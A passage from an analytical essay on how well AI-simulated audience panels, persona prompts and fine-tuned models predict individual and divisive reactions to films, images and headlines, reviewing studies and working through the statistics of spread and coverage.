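The simulated viewers seem most useful when there are few comments, adding six points. But the system without simulated viewers did worse than the video agent alone, so part of their contribution was to offset losses caused by the other agents. The full system had a real but small advantage of 3.5 points over the video agent and about 3 over an ordinary prompt.

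It is also unclear how much would carry over to an unreleased film, because the simulated viewers took their stances from comments in which real people had often already disagreed. The system consults these viewers only when the first three agents disagree, so they can't correct a mistake that all three share. A video can also cause a political row without dividing people's tastes.

Another approach doesn't use personas. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) describes models trained to predict from an item itself how much people's ratings of it will vary, or the full distribution of those ratings. The ratings concern inappropriate language, not art. A similar model could predict that a film will split its audience, though it wouldn't identify which viewers would like it.

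Commercial evidence is about averages. iScreeningRoom says it kept eight films out of the training and tuning of its AI system, and that the system's predicted scores for them were within about a quarter of a point, on average, of those from its own human audiences. This is the vendor's own figure from a small test, and the announcement includes no comparison with a simple guess, such as the average score of earlier films.

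Even if the error is typical, it provides no information about divisive films, because the cult film with ratings of 9.5 and 4.83 has the same average as a film that everybody rates 6. The company also matches its human audiences to each film by interest, which probably leaves out many of the people who would hate the film. The company says these audiences' scores were within one point of public IMDb ratings for 32 of 36 films.

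*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compares a panel of ten personas with a prompt for one generic reader, using the results of real headline experiments by the website Upworthy. Both methods produce the same number of scores, so the comparison isolates what the personas contribute. The study concerns which headline gets the stronger response overall, not which one divides readers, but researchers could adapt its design to cult works.

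Informal tests are even weaker evidence. TheWrap, an entertainment news site, ran several film scripts through Quilty, an AI tool that removes identifying details before scoring. *Christy*, a box-office flop, got the highest score, above *Die Hard*. The journalists chose the films without a strict method, picked *Christy* because it had flopped, and noted that the tool assumed a release in 2027 or 2028.

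Older forecasting systems had trouble with surprise hits too. Fortune (2017) reported that the start-up Vault, which used decades of box-office data, failed to predict the success of the horror satire *Get Out* because it underestimated the film's social media buzz. Vault's head said that about 75% of its predictions came close to a film's opening revenue. A system can therefore be accurate for most films and still fail on unusual ones.

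### Choosing between drafts

Panels may do more harm while a work is still changing. Suppose the cult film has five strange scenes, and each adds 0.7 points to every fan's rating and takes 0.3 points off everyone else's. Fans are 25% of the audience, so cutting one scene raises the average rating by 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.05 points, and a director who follows the average will cut all five.

| | Fans (25%) | Everyone else (75%) | Average |
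|---|---|---|---|
| All five scenes | 9.5 | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| After three cuts | 7.4 | 5.73 | 6.15 |
| After five cuts | 6.0 | 6.33 | 6.25 |

Each cut raised the film's average score, but the film now has no devotees and no strong opponents. The same would happen with a perfect panel or real test audiences, because the problem is choosing cuts by their average score.

A panel with too few fans makes it worse. If fans are only 5% of the judges, each cut appears to gain 0.25 points instead of 0.05. The panel will also recommend cuts that lower the real average. Take a sixth scene that adds 1.2 points for fans and costs everyone else 0.3. It raises the real audience's average by 0.075 but lowers the panel's by 0.225. In general, a scene raises the average only if:

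gain per fan / loss per other viewer > share of others / share of fans

The right-hand side is 3 for the real audience but 19 for the panel, where a scene would have to please each fan 19 times as much as it bothers anyone else.

A director can avoid part of this by looking at the share of people who give each draft a 9 or 10, but only if the panel includes such people. A fairly small human audience would do better. If a quarter of the public would love the film, fifty randomly chosen viewers should include twelve or thirteen fans, and the chance of finding fewer than five is about 1 in 500. A smaller following needs a larger sample, because if only one viewer in twenty would love the film, a group of fifty has an 8% chance of containing no fans.

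Test screenings with human audiences can mislead too. The film blogger Ruimy (2025), in *Should I Keep Posting Early Test Screening Reactions?*, notes that *Sinners* and *Hamnet* had mixed previews before wider audiences praised them. A preview audience is a small group on a single night and may not resemble the people who later seek the film out.

Combining a panel with human answers helps only within limits. In a study of Korean media habits, Kim and Cho used 30% of the real survey answers to correct their two panels, which cut the typical error from 18.3 and 15.1 percentage points to 4.9 and 4.4. Using that 30% directly, without a panel, gave an error of 3.6 points. For groups the survey had covered, the corrected panels beat the real answers alone only when there were fewer than roughly 250 to 860 of those answers, and then by at most 2.3 points. A film-maker with fifty test viewers might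 therefore benefit somewhat from a panel. But Kim and Cho corrected estimates of the overall percentage of people who use a service, and nobody has shown that the same correction can detect a cult film's fans when the panel has missed them.

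## Personas built from real people's ratings, histories and interviews

Personas built from real people's data are the obvious fix for a panel whose judges all share the same taste, because they can include the films a person has loved and hated.

### The interview experiment

The approach became widely known in 2024, through interviews rather than ratings. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 1,052 American adults each spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. A language model then read one person's transcript and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as that person. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several kinds of record:

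| Source of the predicted answers | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Personas built from demographics close only about 5% of the gap between how often guessing the most common answer is right and how often people repeat their own answers. Personas built from an interview close half of the gap, and those built from an interview and survey answers close two-thirds.

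The panel's answers also became more varied, with the spread ratio rising from 0.70 for demographic personas to 0.87 for the fullest ones. On questions with graded answers, people's first and second answers correlated at 0.76, so even a perfect predictor of their stable views would have a ratio of about √0.76, or 0.87. The remaining problem is that a simulated person's answers to different questions are too strongly correlated. The average correlation between two questions was 0.12 for people, 0.36 for demographic personas and 0.21 for the fullest ones. Removing the noise from people's answers would raise their average only to about 0.16.

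These questions covered subjects such as politics, religion and family. The gains did not extend to games played for real money, where the fullest personas predicted people's choices no better than demographics did. The interviews seem to have helped where they overlapped with the questions. They contained explicit answers to about one in ten scored questions, and evidence from which the model could infer answers to about four in ten. Length mattered much less. Deleting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

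Simile, a start-up based on the interview research, recently raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues. The interview method had not yet been tested on taste.

### From a viewing history to a rating

Most film viewers have never given a two-hour interview, but many have left a trail of ratings. Bougie and Watanabe (2025), in *SimUSER*, describe how to turn that trail into a simulated judge:

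1. The program picks 50 items at random from the person's history. It counts ratings of 4 or 5 as likes and ratings below 3 as dislikes.
2. A language model summarises the person's taste, then invents five personas that could fit the history, each with an age, an occupation and a personality.
3. The model scores how well each persona fits samples of this person's history and samples of other people's. The program keeps the persona with the largest difference between the two.
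4. The person's average rating decides whether the prompt calls the judge "not picky", "moderately picky" or "extremely picky". The cut-offs are 4.5 and 3.5 stars.
5. When the judge meets a new film, the program retrieves the five most relevant entries from the person's history. It adds three similar films, which it finds through links such as shared actors.
6. The judge reads all this and gives a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers compare it with the person's real rating, which they had kept out of the history.

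The fourth step supplies a coarse version of leniency in the four-part formula for a rating. Individual taste has to come from the summary and the retrieved films. The invented age and occupation are a risk because Li and colleagues found that invented details can make a panel less like real people.

A simpler method is to put a person's whole record into the prompt. Peng and colleagues did this with about 128,000 characters of survey answers per person. A summary of about 13,000 characters worked nearly as well, so a longer prompt does not necessarily make a persona more individual.

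### Judges who rank well but think alike

*The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026) is the largest test of whether real histories make a panel as varied as its audience. The researchers used reviews by about 268,000 Amazon users to build a taste space, in which users with similar preferences are close together. They trained it with a "multi-prototype" version of the Bradley–Terry model, which fits each user's position to that user's preferences between products. "Multi-prototype" usually means that one user can have several centres of taste, such as camping gear and baby toys.

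Two open-weight language models then simulated users, with personas that were either grounded in a real user's history or free-form. Each simulated user reacted to a varied set of test products. Semantic similarity rating, the method Maier and colleagues proposed for purchase surveys, converted these reactions into ratings, which placed each simulated user in the same space as the real ones.

Grounding cut one measure of the distance between the simulated and real distributions about 30-fold. Such distances usually depend heavily on how far apart the centres of the two distributions are, so shifting the whole panel towards the real centre can shrink them a great deal without making the judges differ more from one another.

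Coverage, the share of real users with a simulated user close by, was only 4.6% to 9.4%. A small panel normally misses some users. But if "close" means no farther away than a person's fifth-nearest neighbour, as in the personality study by Xiao and colleagues, expected coverage would be 97% for a perfect panel as large as the human group. By the same definition, a random sample of one or two real users per hundred would match the observed coverage.

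The simulated users were also far too alike. Their average cosine similarity was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users. A cosine of 1 means that two users' positions lie in the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. As angles, these averages correspond to about 8 to 20 degrees between simulated users and 47 to 56 degrees between real ones. If every position has length 1, then in a large group:

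variance of the group = 1 − average cosine between its members

This gives a variance of 0.01 to 0.06 for the simulated users and 0.32 to 0.44 for the real ones. The panel therefore has between 2% and 19% of the human variance, or a spread ratio of 0.15 to 0.43. That is lower than for most of the survey panels described earlier, even though these personas started from real purchases.

Some of the gap may come from how the positions were measured. Real users' positions reflect ratings they chose to post, whereas simulated users' positions depend on written reactions and a formula that spreads each reaction over several ratings. If the encoder uses the average of that spread, its input will be milder than the opinion the judge expressed. But only a very large distortion of this kind would explain coverage below 10%, and the gap appeared with both models and in all four product groups.

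Rank accuracy was 0.72 to 0.85, so checking only whether each judge ranked products correctly would have missed all this. The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe shows how. Their simulated judges had no individual taste, so all three put the thriller first, the musical second and the slow drama last.

| | Pairs with a clear preference | Pairs the judge orders correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 |
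| Chloe | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

Six out of eight is a rank accuracy of 0.75, well inside the range for the Amazon panels. Yet once leniency is subtracted, the three judges are identical and their cosine is 1. In general, if every judge sides with the majority in every pair:

rank accuracy = average share of people who side with the majority

When 78% of people typically prefer the more popular of two products, a panel that always picks the more popular one predicts individual preferences with an accuracy of 0.78. Its mistakes are all about people who prefer the less popular product, and they are the most important people to represent when the work is divisive.

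### Matching all films at once

Two studies of film ratings seem to show the opposite. In *SimUSER*, judges simulated by GPT-4o mini came closer to real ratings than earlier simulations did. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on people's recorded choices. For each choice, the model compared what the person did with up to three alternatives and learned to explain why the person's own choice suited them better. For film ratings, the alternatives were other star ratings.

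The typical errors on MovieLens, in stars, were:

| | Error |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a standard recommender method | 1.21 |
| Agent4Rec, an earlier simulation | 0.76 |
| SimUSER without a persona | 0.58 |
| SimUSER | 0.50 |
| AlignUSER | 0.47 |
| AlignUSER+, with SimUSER's extra memory | 0.43 |

SimUSER's judges kept the person's viewing history in memory even "without a persona", so the drop from 0.58 to 0.50 reflects the loss of only the taste summary and persona. The system also did better than other systems on films unfamiliar to the model, because it could compare them with similar, familiar ones, which would be useful for an unreleased film.

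These errors are hard to take at face value. The winning entry in the Netflix contest had an error of 0.86, probably close to the limit for those data. MovieLens users may be more consistent, but halving that error would be extraordinary. The standard recommender is a weak baseline, since its error was higher than the 1.13 obtained by predicting the overall average for every Netflix rating. Neither study reports the error from predicting each film's average rating.

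Another test in both papers raises further doubts. Judges had to pick out the films their person had watched from a list of 20. At a ratio of nine unwatched films to each watched one, SimUSER's precision (84%) and recall (35%) imply that it classified about 93% of the films correctly, but the paper reports an accuracy of 68%. Calling every film unwatched would give an accuracy of 90%. AlignUSER's reported accuracy is also inconsistent with its precision and recall.

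AlignUSER's judges may also have seen average ratings, which a forecaster wouldn't have before a film's release. The rating test may have used the pages they browse, which show the person's past rating of a film if there is one and otherwise an average from the dataset.

Both studies also compare the distribution of simulated ratings with the real one, and find a close match. Most ratings are 4s and few are 1s or 2s. Bougie and colleagues report that AlignUSER comes closest. But this comparison pools the ratings of all films, and a panel can match it perfectly while its judges never disagree:

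| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Panel | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

Each row contains four 2s, four 3s, four 4s and four 5s, so the pooled distributions are identical. But the audience is divided over every film and the panel over none, which makes its spread ratio zero for all four. The reason is that the variance of pooled ratings has two sources:

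variance of all ratings = variance of the work means + average variance within works

A panel can match the total variance of human ratings and still have too little variance within films, if it has too much between them. In the Netflix data, differences between films account for only 13% of the variance, and the other 87% is within films. If differences between films made up 60% of such a panel's variance, the variance within films would be 40% instead of 87%, and the typical spread ratio would be √(40/87), or 0.68. Neither SimUSER nor AlignUSER reports the spread for individual films, so we can't tell whether their panels have this problem.

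Pooling the ratings of different people causes a similar problem. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, found that shifting or stretching each person's predicted scores could raise a pooled correlation without changing which images the model expected that person to prefer. SimUSER's pickiness setting could improve pooled results in the same way. Ryu and Yanaka therefore compute a separate correlation for each person and average them, which measures only how well the model predicts the order in which each person ranks the images.

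### Predicting one person's taste in images

Pictures suit this stricter kind of test because one person can rate hundreds in a few hours. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), 30 people in Japan rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. All were in their twenties, and 25 were men. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then asked each person 35 questions in a text chat about the subjects and stories they liked in pictures, the emotions that images aroused in them, and their tastes in general.

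To predict a person's ratings of photographs, Abe and colleagues train an ordinary image network on many other people's ratings, then on 255 of the person's own, and keep 45 photographs for the test. A language model uses the interview and the photographs whose ratings earlier attempts predicted worst to propose features that might matter to this person. A second language model scores how strongly each photograph shows each feature, and a statistical model combines these scores with the network's prediction.

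The full system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the image network alone, a statistically significant improvement of 2.3%. The improvement was much larger for the photographs people loved, with the error falling by 21% on average across the 59 ratings of 5.

However, the interview contributed very little. When Abe and colleagues removed it and let the language model propose features from the ratings alone, the error was 0.552, a difference of only 0.003 points. They nevertheless conclude that the interview is crucial, because without it the improvement over the network was no longer significant. The interview might matter more for someone who has rated nothing, but every version in this comparison was given 255 ratings.

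The title's claim about humans rests on a demanding task. Five other participants tried to predict each person's ratings after seeing that person's 255 ratings and a summary of the interview. The table shows how often each method beat the best of the five:

| Predictor | Ratings from the person | Wins out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 255 | 22 |
| Image network alone | 255 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 12 | 17 |
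| GPT-4o | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 14 |
| The person's own second rating | – | 14 |
| Average of the other participants | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 5 |

The image network won as often as the full system, so beating people did not require the interview or a language model. The language models on their own are closest to an ordinary data-grounded persona. Given only 12 ratings of similar photographs, most of them won more often than the average of the other participants, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse.

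The full system also predicted people's ratings better than their own second ratings did, two weeks or more later. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. There is a simpler explanation. A second rating contains fresh noise, whereas a steady prediction does not:

average squared error of a perfect predictor = variance of the noise

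average squared difference between two ratings = 2 × variance of the noise

A predictor can therefore estimate a person's stable taste imperfectly and still match their original answers better than their own second attempt does. This is encouraging for simulated judges, since much of the remaining error may be impossible to remove.

### Borrowing from people with similar tastes

Few people will rate 255 pictures to help build a panel. In *Undertone*, Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026) tried to learn a person's taste from ten. They asked six open vision-language models to rate each image from 1 to 10, and recorded the probability of each rating and part of the model's internal state. They combined these measurements with data from three image encoders to describe each image with 390 numbers. They did not train the models further or ask them to play a person.

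Next, for each of several hundred other raters, the method finds the weights that best predict that rater's scores from these numbers. The average weights describe the crowd's taste, and the differences between raters' weights show how individual tastes depart from it, such as through a liking for abstract art. The method then needs a new person's ratings only to work out which of these known departures apply to them.

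The calculation is easiest to follow for a single feature. If n is the number of images the new person has rated, then:

weight used = crowd's weight + k × (weight from the person's own ratings − crowd's weight)

k = n × variance between people / (n × variance between people + variance of the noise)

Suppose the variance between people is a tenth of the noise variance. With no ratings from a person, k is 0 and the prediction is based entirely on the crowd's ratings. With ten ratings, k is 0.5 and the prediction moves halfway towards the person's own data. With 100 ratings, k is 0.91.

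Jadhav and colleagues tested the method on 200 people who had rated photographs and 200 who had rated artworks from the LAPIS collection. They also looked at the 50 raters of photographs who agreed least with the crowd. The figures are average correlations between the predicted and actual order of each person's images:

| | Photographs | Unusual raters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the models directly | 0.600 | 0.435 | 0.281 |
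| Crowd's taste only | 0.640 | 0.457 | 0.421 |
| 10 own ratings only | 0.325 | 0.246 | 0.265 |
| Crowd and 10 own ratings | 0.648 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| 100 own ratings only | 0.606 | 0.464 | 0.554 |
| Crowd and 100 own ratings | 0.676 | 0.524 | 0.627 |

For photographs, predicting the crowd's taste accounts for nearly all of Undertone's score. Adding ten of a person's own ratings raises the score by 0.008, and adding 100 raises it by 0.037. The best earlier published results on the same test were 0.581 with ten ratings and 0.620 with 100, and Undertone beats both without any information about the person. A high score for "personalised" prediction can therefore come almost entirely from a good estimate of the average.

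Personal ratings help much more with artworks. The models' default taste correlates only weakly with an individual's (0.281), and the crowd's taste reaches only 0.421. A hundred of the person's own ratings raise the correlation to 0.627. The gain is probably larger because people disagree more about these works, as Higashi's analysis of the same collection also suggests.

The method does pick up some individual differences. When Jadhav and colleagues replaced a person's 100 photograph ratings with a randomly chosen other person's ratings of the same photographs, the correlation fell by 0.051.

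Networks trained specifically on one collection can outperform Undertone on that collection. On another test with the same photographs, such networks reached up to 0.739 with 100 ratings, compared with 0.678 for Undertone. Jadhav and colleagues think this is because those networks begin with a better model of the crowd. But they can transfer badly, and one that reached 0.62 or more on photographs reached only 0.206 on artworks.

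Undertone's larger weakness for cult works is that it captures only those departures from the crowd that other raters have also shown. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that it works least well for people who are unlike any other rater. Its predictions also stay close to the crowd until a person has rated many images, so a panel built from ten ratings per person would probably vary too little. The study measures how well the method ranks each person's images, but does not report the panel's coverage or spread.

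### Ratings of similar works or general biography

Ratings of similar works are the most useful record for predicting taste. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in surveys, where a person's earlier answer to the same question predicted their new answer far better than a twin built from their other answers. When Peng and colleagues built twins from people's full survey records instead of just their demographics, the average correlation with those people's new answers rose only from 0.145 to 0.197. The gain was much larger for some questions, such as one about feeling a lack of control, where the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555. But correlations tended to be lower for questions that asked for a positive or negative evaluation, as a film rating does.

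A life story is most likely to help when it includes evidence about taste, such as a mention in an interview that the person walked out of three musicals. *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026) reports that longer or more fluent summaries by a model did not make up for missing facts from the person, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that adding attributes to invented personas made them more alike. Interviews are also expensive. Participants in the two-hour study received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys, whereas a streaming service already has its customers' ratings.

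Someone building a film panel should therefore start with viewers who have rated many films of the same kind, including some they disliked. They should test the panel on films missing from those viewers' records and compare its ratings with the audience's for each film. If the panel predicts the ratings equally well after the records are swapped among its judges, its predictions don't depend on which viewer's record each judge has.

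But the right data isn't enough, since the Amazon personas also came from people's histories with products and were still nearly identical. The difference may lie in how each method uses the record. With a persona prompt, the model must infer how a person's taste departs from its own default, while Undertone learns from hundreds of other people what such departures look like. The two studies used different items and measures, so comparing them can't show whether this is the reason. A direct test would place Undertone's predictions for a few hundred people in a taste space like the Amazon one and measure how many real people they cover.

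## Fine-tuning on human answers and behaviour

Unlike a persona prompt, which only gives a model information about a person, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Its effect on diversity depends on what the training rewards. Developers have trained models to play characters convincingly, to reproduce the distribution of a group's answers, and to predict what audiences do. These goals all differ somewhat from giving a panel the individual tastes of its audience.

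### Training models to play characters

A simulated judge is a kind of character, so training a model on role play might make judges more distinct. Xiao and colleagues compared models before and after such training, using the same personality questionnaire and measures as in their other tests. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama 3.1 8B after further training on characters from literature, and CoSER-Qwen-32B is Qwen3-32B after similar training. HER-32B also started from Qwen3-32B, but its developers followed the role-play training with reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers.

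| | Effective answers | Coverage | Dimensionality | Hopkins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.36 | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 |
| – after role-play training | 1.36 | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.23 | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 |
| – after role-play training | 2.35 | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 |
| – after reinforcement learning too | 3.58 | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 |
| Humans | 3.69 | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 |

Role-play training narrowed the range of answers from both panels. The Llama judges gave the neutral answer 84% of the time and never chose a 2 or a 4. They also followed their personas less closely, with the correlation between assigned and expressed traits falling from 0.92 to 0.80.

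Reinforcement learning brought the range of answers almost back to the human level, but coverage fell again, meaning fewer real people had a judge close to them. In another version of the study, HER-32B's coverage is 0.49, still down from 0.56. Some of the new variety may be chance, because the persona explained 22% of the variation in HER-32B's language in the self-introductions, compared with 34% for Qwen3-32B.

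The Qwen comparison is approximate because Xiao and colleagues trained CoSER-Qwen-32B as a stand-in for HER-32B's intermediate stage. The narrowing depends on the task. On the moral dilemmas, role-play training raised the Llama model's effective number of answers from 2.99 to 4.27, but there are no human answers to compare with, so it is unclear whether this was an improvement.

### Matching how a group's answers divide

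A more direct approach is to train the model on the human distribution itself. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did this with opinion polls. Each training example names a group, such as people living in the American South, and asks a multiple-choice question. The target is the share of that group who gave each answer, and the training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, known as the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

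penalty = sum over answers of: human share × ln(human share / model's probability)

If 60% of a group like a film and 40% don't, and the model gives "like" a probability of 0.95, the penalty is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05), which is −0.28 + 0.83, or about 0.56.

| Model's probability of "like" | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.56 |
| 99% | 1.18 |

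The penalty is zero only when the model's probabilities match the human shares, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for a real minority approaches zero. Ordinary post-training instead favours always answering "like". Suh and colleagues chose the forward version of this penalty because it pushes the model to cover every answer that people often give. Swapping the human shares and the model's probabilities in the formula would cap the penalty for always answering "like" at ln(1/0.6), or 0.51.

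The penalty protects small minorities less. If 5% of a group love a cult film and the model predicts 1%, the prediction leaves out four out of five fans, but the penalty is only 0.04. The penalty is about the same for predicting 73% instead of 60% for the first film.

The training set contained 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center polls and the answers of 22 groups. Suh and colleagues measured error by how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. On topics absent from training, the smallest model's error fell from 0.173 with the best prompt to 0.106, and the largest model's fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Assuming that every answer is equally common gives an error of 0.178, and a fresh sample of real people gives 0.031. The smallest model was hardly better than an even split before training, but afterwards it beat a prompted model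 ten times its size. Across the four models, the error fell by 32% to 40% (the paper's summary gives 32% to 46%). It fell by similar amounts on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

Fine-tuning also made differences between groups more realistic. People with similar levels of education tend to answer alike, and the tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education after seeing only two of them in training, while the untuned model did not. This is progress from the caricatures in the music panels, where nearly every white judge liked folk.

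Training on only the most common answer has a very different effect. Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, an earlier method combining models trained on different communities' text. It picked a group's most common answer more often than simple prompting did, but its error on the full distribution was 0.285, much higher than the error from assuming an even split across the answers.

A model can match the distribution of a group's answers to each question without reproducing how one person's answers relate to each other. Suppose 40% of a group love one slow drama and 40% love another. If a panel draws each judge's two answers independently, about 16% of its judges will love both. Among real people the figure could be close to 40%, because the same viewers tend to love both films. The panel would match the group's opinion of each film but have no judges with a consistent taste for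 slow drama.

### Mixing personas in learned proportions

Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, match a population without changing the language model. Their method first sorts real reviews into 100 clusters, and a language model writes a persona that summarises each cluster. A small separate network then learns how often to use each persona, and which real review to put beside it in the prompt as an example:

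probability of a response = sum over personas and examples of: weight of persona × weight of example for that persona × model's probability of the response

The weights depend on the work. Personas that write like critics can get more weight for an art-house film, and those that write like casual viewers can get more for an action film. Training adjusts the weights and the randomness of each persona's word choice to make the real reviews as probable as possible.

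With Llama 3 8B, the method produced film reviews, restaurant reviews and news articles much closer to human ones than four other prompting methods did. A score comparing the centre and spread of the generated and human texts improved by 58% on average over the best alternative. The variety of the generated texts also came closer to the human level on all four datasets.

Most of the improvement came from the real examples. For news articles, removing them increased the distance between generated and human text from 0.95 to 3.69, while replacing the data-based personas with generic ones written by GPT-4 increased it only to 1.67. Another variant, which picked personas at random, matched the human level of variety slightly better than the full method did, but its texts were nearly twice as far from human text, so they varied about as much as human texts but differed more from them in content.

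All these scores pool texts about many works. Bui and colleagues didn't measure whether one film received both enthusiastic and hostile reviews in the right proportions. The method also doesn't link examples to particular people, which protects privacy but means no simulated reviewer has one person's taste.

### When the added variety is noise

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can restore the spread of answers while losing individuals' particular reactions comes from Ahn and colleagues. They compared two sets of digital twins with fine-tuned versions that the twins' developers had released. For the Megastudy, the developers had trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers. For Twin-2K-500, they had lightly trained GPT-4.1 mini on 500 people's personas and answers. The person-by-item signal is a person's lasting reaction to a particular question, measured in percentage points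 of the variance in deviations from the average answer.

| | Megastudy, before | After | Twin-2K-500, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio | 0.63 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Person-by-item signal recovered | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with average human answers | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

Fine-tuning almost corrected the spread of the Megastudy twins, but it also removed 60% of their information about individuals, which a buyer who checked only the spread would miss. In the other dataset, the loss was over 90%.

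The extra spread in the twins' answers seems to have been about as informative as noise. Raising the ratio from 0.63 to 0.93 multiplies the variance of their answers by (0.93/0.63)², or about 2.2. If all the added variation had been random, the recovered signal would have dropped from 4.31 to about 2.0, and it actually dropped to 1.71. But noise doesn't explain why the typical gap between simulated and human averages on the Megastudy also grew, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

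Fine-tuning can also reduce the spread. When Ziaei tuned a post-trained Llama model on the World Values Survey, exact matches with participants' answers rose from about 50% to 57.9%, but the spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Western populations kept 70% to 87% of their spread, while Nigeria kept 11%. On one question, the tuned model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 participants. Ziaei's data resemble Suh and colleagues' polls, so the results probably differ because of the training target. Suh and colleagues trained on the share of a group that gave each answer, while Ziaei's judges each had to predict one participant's answers. The safest guess about one person is usually a common answer.

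*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to increase or reduce variety. Models can start out too uniform or too varied for a given dataset, and training can move them towards the right amount of variety in either case. That fits these mixed results, but a model can match the amount of variety in a dataset without varying in the same ways.

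Chiron, a model from November 2026, shows what a panel can achieve by matching only the spread of human answers. Ye, Huo and colleagues wanted to train it on social-science experiments (*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, 2026), but researchers rarely publish individual answers, so the team built artificial participants. They took answers from a range of language models and changed as few as possible until each group's average and standard deviation matched the published human figures. Participants in a group share a prompt but have different answers, which teaches the model to vary its replies.

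In 15 experiments absent from its training data, Chiron estimated effect sizes with a typical error of 0.22, while the prompted models GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had errors between 1.25 and 3.90. Effect size here is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so a panel with too little spread exaggerates it. For example, if a change in wording raises the average by 0.5 points and people's standard deviation is 1, the effect size is 0.5. A panel with the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.2 would give an effect size of 2.5.

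Published averages and standard deviations contain almost no information about which answers the same person tends to give. In the artificial participants, those links between answers come largely from the language models that wrote the first draft of the answers. Chiron was also trained separately on real people's questionnaires, and it correctly predicted 50% of individuals' withheld answers, compared with 39% to 42% for the prompted models. None of this covered taste in creative work.

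### Training on what audiences do

People may say they dislike clickbait and still click on it. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) trained models on behaviour instead of stated opinions. Their main data come from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015 by showing each visitor one at random. Because of this random assignment, the wording explains any real difference in clicks within a test.

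Jung and An trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on headline tests from before October 2014, then had it pick the winner in 2,892 later pairs whose click rates clearly differed. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen 8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Simple text classifier, trained on clicks | 74.7% |
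| Qwen 0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen 8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

The 86.5% result comes from training with the same objective that Suh and colleagues used, but with each headline's share of the clicks in place of a group's share of the answers. A version trained on the raw counts reached 87.4%, a difference too small to call a real improvement.

More elaborate prompting hardly helped. Showing Claude Sonnet 5.5 ten similar pairs with their results brought its accuracy to 71.2%. On a subset of 600 pairs, a Mixture-of-Personas panel was right 71.0% of the time, against 87.0% for the trained 8B model. Jung and An also report that in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, ten personas ranked Upworthy headlines worse than a single prompt for a generic reader did.

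Part of the reason is that the models misjudge what attracts readers. Headlines with question marks tended to lose, but the untrained 8B model preferred them. Opus 5.5 avoided them, but less than half as strongly as readers did. The trained model avoided them about as strongly as readers did.

These pairs are the easier cases, because Jung and An left out headlines with similar click rates. When the trained model had to choose among all the headlines in a test, about four on average, it picked the best one 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

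Jung and An's results concern an audience's total response, not its diversity. In one test pair, the winning headline had a click rate of 1.20% and the loser 0.27%. The trained model picked the winner, but they had only totals to train it on, so it has no information about which readers clicked or whether the two headlines attracted different people.

Even so, a click rate has one advantage over an average rating for forecasting cult works, because it counts the interested minority and ignores how bored everyone else is. A model trained to predict the share of viewers who give a film a 9 or 10 might have the same advantage.

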